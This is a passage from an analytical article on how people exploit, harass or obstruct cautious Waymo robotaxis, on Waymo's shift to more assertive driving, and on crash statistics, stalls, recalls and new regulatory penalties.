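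Meyhofer blamed the cars' caution, and he may well have been right about the stolen turns. Uber could have counted these encounters from its camera recordings and compared them with encounters between human drivers, but Gizmodo reports only his impressions. The cars also had people on board who could take over, so it is unclear how much of the yielding the software did.

In Arizona, people attacked or vandalised Waymo's vehicles about 20 times in roughly two years, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo. They slashed tyres, pointed a gun and tried to run a car off the road. The attacks were serious, but they gave the attackers no advantage in traffic and didn't depend on how the cars drove.

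The 2023 protests against robotaxis in San Francisco had a political aim. Fortune (2023) describes the city's letters of protest to state regulators after robotaxis disrupted traffic. That January, a witness's friend filmed six Cruise cars stopped at an intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. The companies called the letters a normal part of the regulatory process. Later that year, street protesters immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, joked about whether the cars would ever detect that someone was fooling them.

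The protesters were more like the attackers Wan and colleagues imagined than like pushy drivers, because they wanted the service to fail. Their tactic also depended on the empty driver's seat at least as much as on a cautious policy, since a taxi driver would have got out and removed the cone.

Reports from 2026 describe hostile people trapping passengers inside robotaxis. In January, a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, and screamed at them for "giving money to a robot". The attack lasted six minutes, according to SFist's summary of a New York Times article, and some onlookers cheered the man on. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. The passengers couldn't take control of the car, and the company didn't drive it away remotely. The car left when the man moved far enough away. The police later confirmed Fulop's account.

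In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors. The passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, said he felt safer than he would have in a taxi, because the car's cameras were recording and a human driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet or phone.

These incidents show that if a car will not move when somebody is very close to it, that person can decide when it leaves. The man who attacked Fulop's car would not have saved any travel time by doing so, and the people on e-bikes may have wanted to rob the passenger. This weakness is hard to fix, because a car that pulled away could injure the attacker or a bystander.

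### Why incidents give no rates

Robotaxis make so many trips that there would be many stories of bullying even if people treated them like other cars. AI Directory cites Waymo's figure of about 500,000 paid rides a week. Suppose the car meets another driver at ten stop signs per ride, and drivers wrongly take another car's turn in one of every 50 such meetings, whether or not a human is driving that car. Waymo's cars would then lose 100,000 turns a week without anyone exploiting their caution.

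Fleet growth can also make it look as if people are treating the cars worse. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* says the fleet has grown fivefold, to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. If each car met as much hostility as before, the number of incidents would grow fivefold.

We also don't know what share of incidents people record. In 2026, CNN examined records and videos of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's cars, many of them apparent mistakes by the cars. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). At half a million rides a week, 300 incidents in a year would be one in about 87,000 rides. If people recorded only one incident in 100, the true rate would be about one in 870.

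Some kinds of incident are also more likely to go unreported than others. People are much more likely to film a man punching a robotaxi than a driver who goes through a stop sign two seconds early, so the available reports probably overstate how common hostility is relative to queue-jumping. A failed Arizona bill would have required companies to report near misses to regulators, which might have captured some of the less dramatic encounters.

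### "Confidently assertive"

By June 2025, Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, SFist reported, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Most human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers were testing more humanlike behaviour. He said assertive driving makes the cars "more predictable" because they do what people expect other drivers to do. He also said Waymo's data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen those data.

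Bindley (2025) gave a fuller account that December in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, another product manager at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Bindley compares the old cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but Ludwick's quoted reasons don't mention exploitation and would make sense even if every other driver were considerate.

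The clearest change relevant to exploitation is at four-way stops. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley says that Waymo's cars used to let the other driver go whenever both arrived together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. Waymo's old reputation for yielding may be exaggerated, because in the recordings from before 2021 its cars went first more often than not when they met human drivers at these junctions.

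Going promptly when it has right of way may help an AV, because other drivers can take hesitation as a sign that it is giving up its turn. But Waymo hasn't suggested that its cars would risk a collision to keep their place, so this isn't the credible threat that game theorists describe, and a driver who goes anyway can still expect the car to brake. The new style also didn't help Fulop, whose car stayed put in January 2026, at least seven months after Waymo began changing how its cars drove.

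Some passengers like the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because the cars weren't agile enough. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them downtown, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her.

Other people complain that the cars break rules. Witnesses saw one change lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped another in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn, and a Waymo operator apologised to them through the car's speaker. A San Francisco resident said that, according to a friend, a car slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a complete stop. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road and that those rules can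 conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must either obstruct traffic or cross a double yellow line, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

Pedestrians have noticed Waymos waiting less at crosswalks. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He was surprised but not hurt, and he guessed correctly that Waymo had changed the programming. It is harder to know whether pedestrians in general are worse off. Before the new driving style was reported, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler had already written about Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk, according to a Slashdot summary of his article. Some of Fowler's friends thought the cars were too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

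An AV that makes more rolling starts and crosses more yellow lines does little to stop other drivers from exploiting it. Failing to signal, for example, doesn't discourage a driver who takes the AV's turn at a stop sign. The AV would affect that driver directly, and legally, by holding its place when it has right of way. Critics and supporters of "assertive" driving may therefore mean different behaviours.

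An assertive AV can also take advantage of other people's caution. A Los Angeles Times columnist was riding through Venice Beach at rush hour when her Waymo nudged its way into bumper-to-bumper traffic to make a left turn, and other drivers gave it nasty looks. An AV that merges like this relies on other drivers to stop, much as a pushy driver relies on an AV to stop. Merging this way also keeps the AV from getting stuck, which happened to the timid cars in Yan and colleagues' merging simulation.

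### Did the change affect safety?

No one has published a comparison of how often people took priority from Waymo's cars before and after the change. Waymo has offered only one before-and-after finding, Margines's claim about safety, and outsiders can't check it.

The best independent study of overall crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that also runs crash tests. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

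Lewinsky explains in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the study covers 50 million miles of Waymo's driving, so the lower rate represents only about 64 crashes. The result was not favourable in Austin. The data also end in December 2024, before the first reports of more assertive driving, so the study measures the safety of the more deferential cars.

The table lists its results alongside those of Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company that worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims. The Los Angeles Times reports the Swiss Re figures, and BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reports earlier figures from Waymo.

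| Who produced the figures | Miles covered | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, independent | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo, earlier figures | 127 million | 90% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes |

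The improvement from 90% to 94% rests on very few crashes, so it is weak evidence that assertive cars are safer. Waymo estimates that its cars had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes over the 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 50, and Waymo's cars had three. At the same human rate, a 90% reduction over the first 127 million miles also means about three. The cars therefore had roughly no serious-injury crashes in the next 93 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 21. If the cars' underlying rate had stayed at a tenth of the human rate, the chance of seeing none in those miles would still be about one in eight.

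Airbag crashes are more common, and the reduction in them stayed at 82%. The figures imply about 39 such crashes in the first 127 million miles and 28 in the next 93 million, which is almost the same rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could still have risen by half or fallen by a third. Waymo probably passed 127 million miles around September 2025, when it was already changing the cars' driving style, and it has since expanded to new areas and airports. The totals make it unlikely that the new style had a disastrous effect on serious crashes, but they can't show whether it helped.

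### Seventy-eight serious crashes

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published by the newsletter Understanding AI in April 2026, reviews 78 crashes that Waymo had reported to federal regulators. The crashes happened between August 2025 and March 2026, and each involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

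| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 13 it was moving, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of the remaining five, four happened during stops for passengers and one involved a line of stopped cars.

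The six crashes while yielding are the most relevant to exploitation, because somebody could have caused them by pushing in front of the car. The review doesn't report whether anybody did, or who had right of way. Even if somebody pushed in every time, that would be one serious crash of this kind in about 16 million miles. Human drivers also get hit from behind when they yield, but the review doesn't report how often.

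A self-driving car that seldom hits anything will mostly appear in crash reports because something hit it, so a high share of rear-end crashes doesn't in itself show that the car brakes too much. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IIHS study found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was larger, at 68%, so rear-end crashes make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The same reasoning applies to Google's early record. By 2015, human drivers had rear-ended its cars in 12 of 16 minor crashes, and Fortune suggested that excessive caution might be the reason.

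One driver appears to have rammed a Waymo deliberately. An SUV cut in front of the Waymo, and when the Waymo stopped, the SUV reversed into it twice. The driver took advantage of the Waymo's braking but didn't get anywhere faster, so this looks like hostility. One such case in more than 100 million miles shows that deliberate attacks rarely cause an injury or set off an airbag, but it doesn't show how often people harass the cars in less violent ways.

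The review concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a car not approved for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In another case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Arizona. The car braked but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the vehicle.

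Stopping can be dangerous even when nobody is trying to make the car stop. The review also found a couple of crashes in which a Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites TechCrunch reporting that sudden stops and other mistakes injured dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025.

The possible exception to the pattern is a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and that a human driver could not have braked as quickly. The review notes that the car was just outside a 15 mph school zone at drop-off time and could perhaps have driven more slowly.

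These reports are limited as evidence about caution because Waymo wrote them and they cover only crashes serious enough for the review. They don't include cases where a robotaxi loses its turn at every junction, or blocks a street for an hour, without a collision.

### Stalled cars and new penalties

Robotaxis still stop in places where they block other traffic. According to Entrepreneur, Waymo's cars blocked intersections after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some people were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city that November after cars stopped on flooded streets. Waymo had also suspended service there in December 2025, when a power cut left its cars blocking roads.

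BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that residents of a cul-de-sac put up a traffic-calming sign because Waymo's cars kept circling through. The sign left a dozen or more cars stuck there, an effect similar to the needless stops that PlanFuzz found in simulation. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction, rather than an object or another road user, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

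Emergency crews have the strongest complaint. In March 2026, a Waymo spent about two minutes blocking an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, has documented a "clear pattern" of AVs interfering with first responders. Regulators disagree with the industry's description of such situations as rare "edge cases", and one wrote in July that emergency scenes are neither rare nor extreme.

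These stalls give governments a reason to penalise excessive caution, although they aren't exploitation. AI Directory reports that California planned rules for July 2026 requiring AV companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The rules would also let emergency officials order AVs to leave an area within two minutes. SFist reports that Los Angeles officials support a law penalising robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

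Traffic laws also limit how assertive the cars can be. When police stopped the Waymo in San Bruno, California had no way to cite a car without a driver. Police can now issue notices of noncompliance, which could apply to an illegal U-turn as well as to a blocked intersection. A company therefore can't keep its cars from obstructing traffic just by programming them to ignore inconvenient laws.

The freeway ban of November 2026 was a response to two incidents in which robotaxis drove with too little caution. In one, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers, who had to block it with their patrol cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Before the ban, Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

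*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after nearly a dozen had driven into closed freeway lanes. An earlier recall, in June, followed 13 entries into freeway construction zones, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The stated fault was a failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes. That differs from a deliberate choice to drive assertively, but a car that keeps moving when it misunderstands a scene is more dangerous than one that stops.

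The new obstruction rules put pressure on the companies rather than on the people who obstruct their cars. A robotaxi surrounded by hostile people at a junction blocks traffic as much as one with a software fault. If police penalised the company in both cases, people could cause the company legal trouble as well as delay by obstructing its cars.
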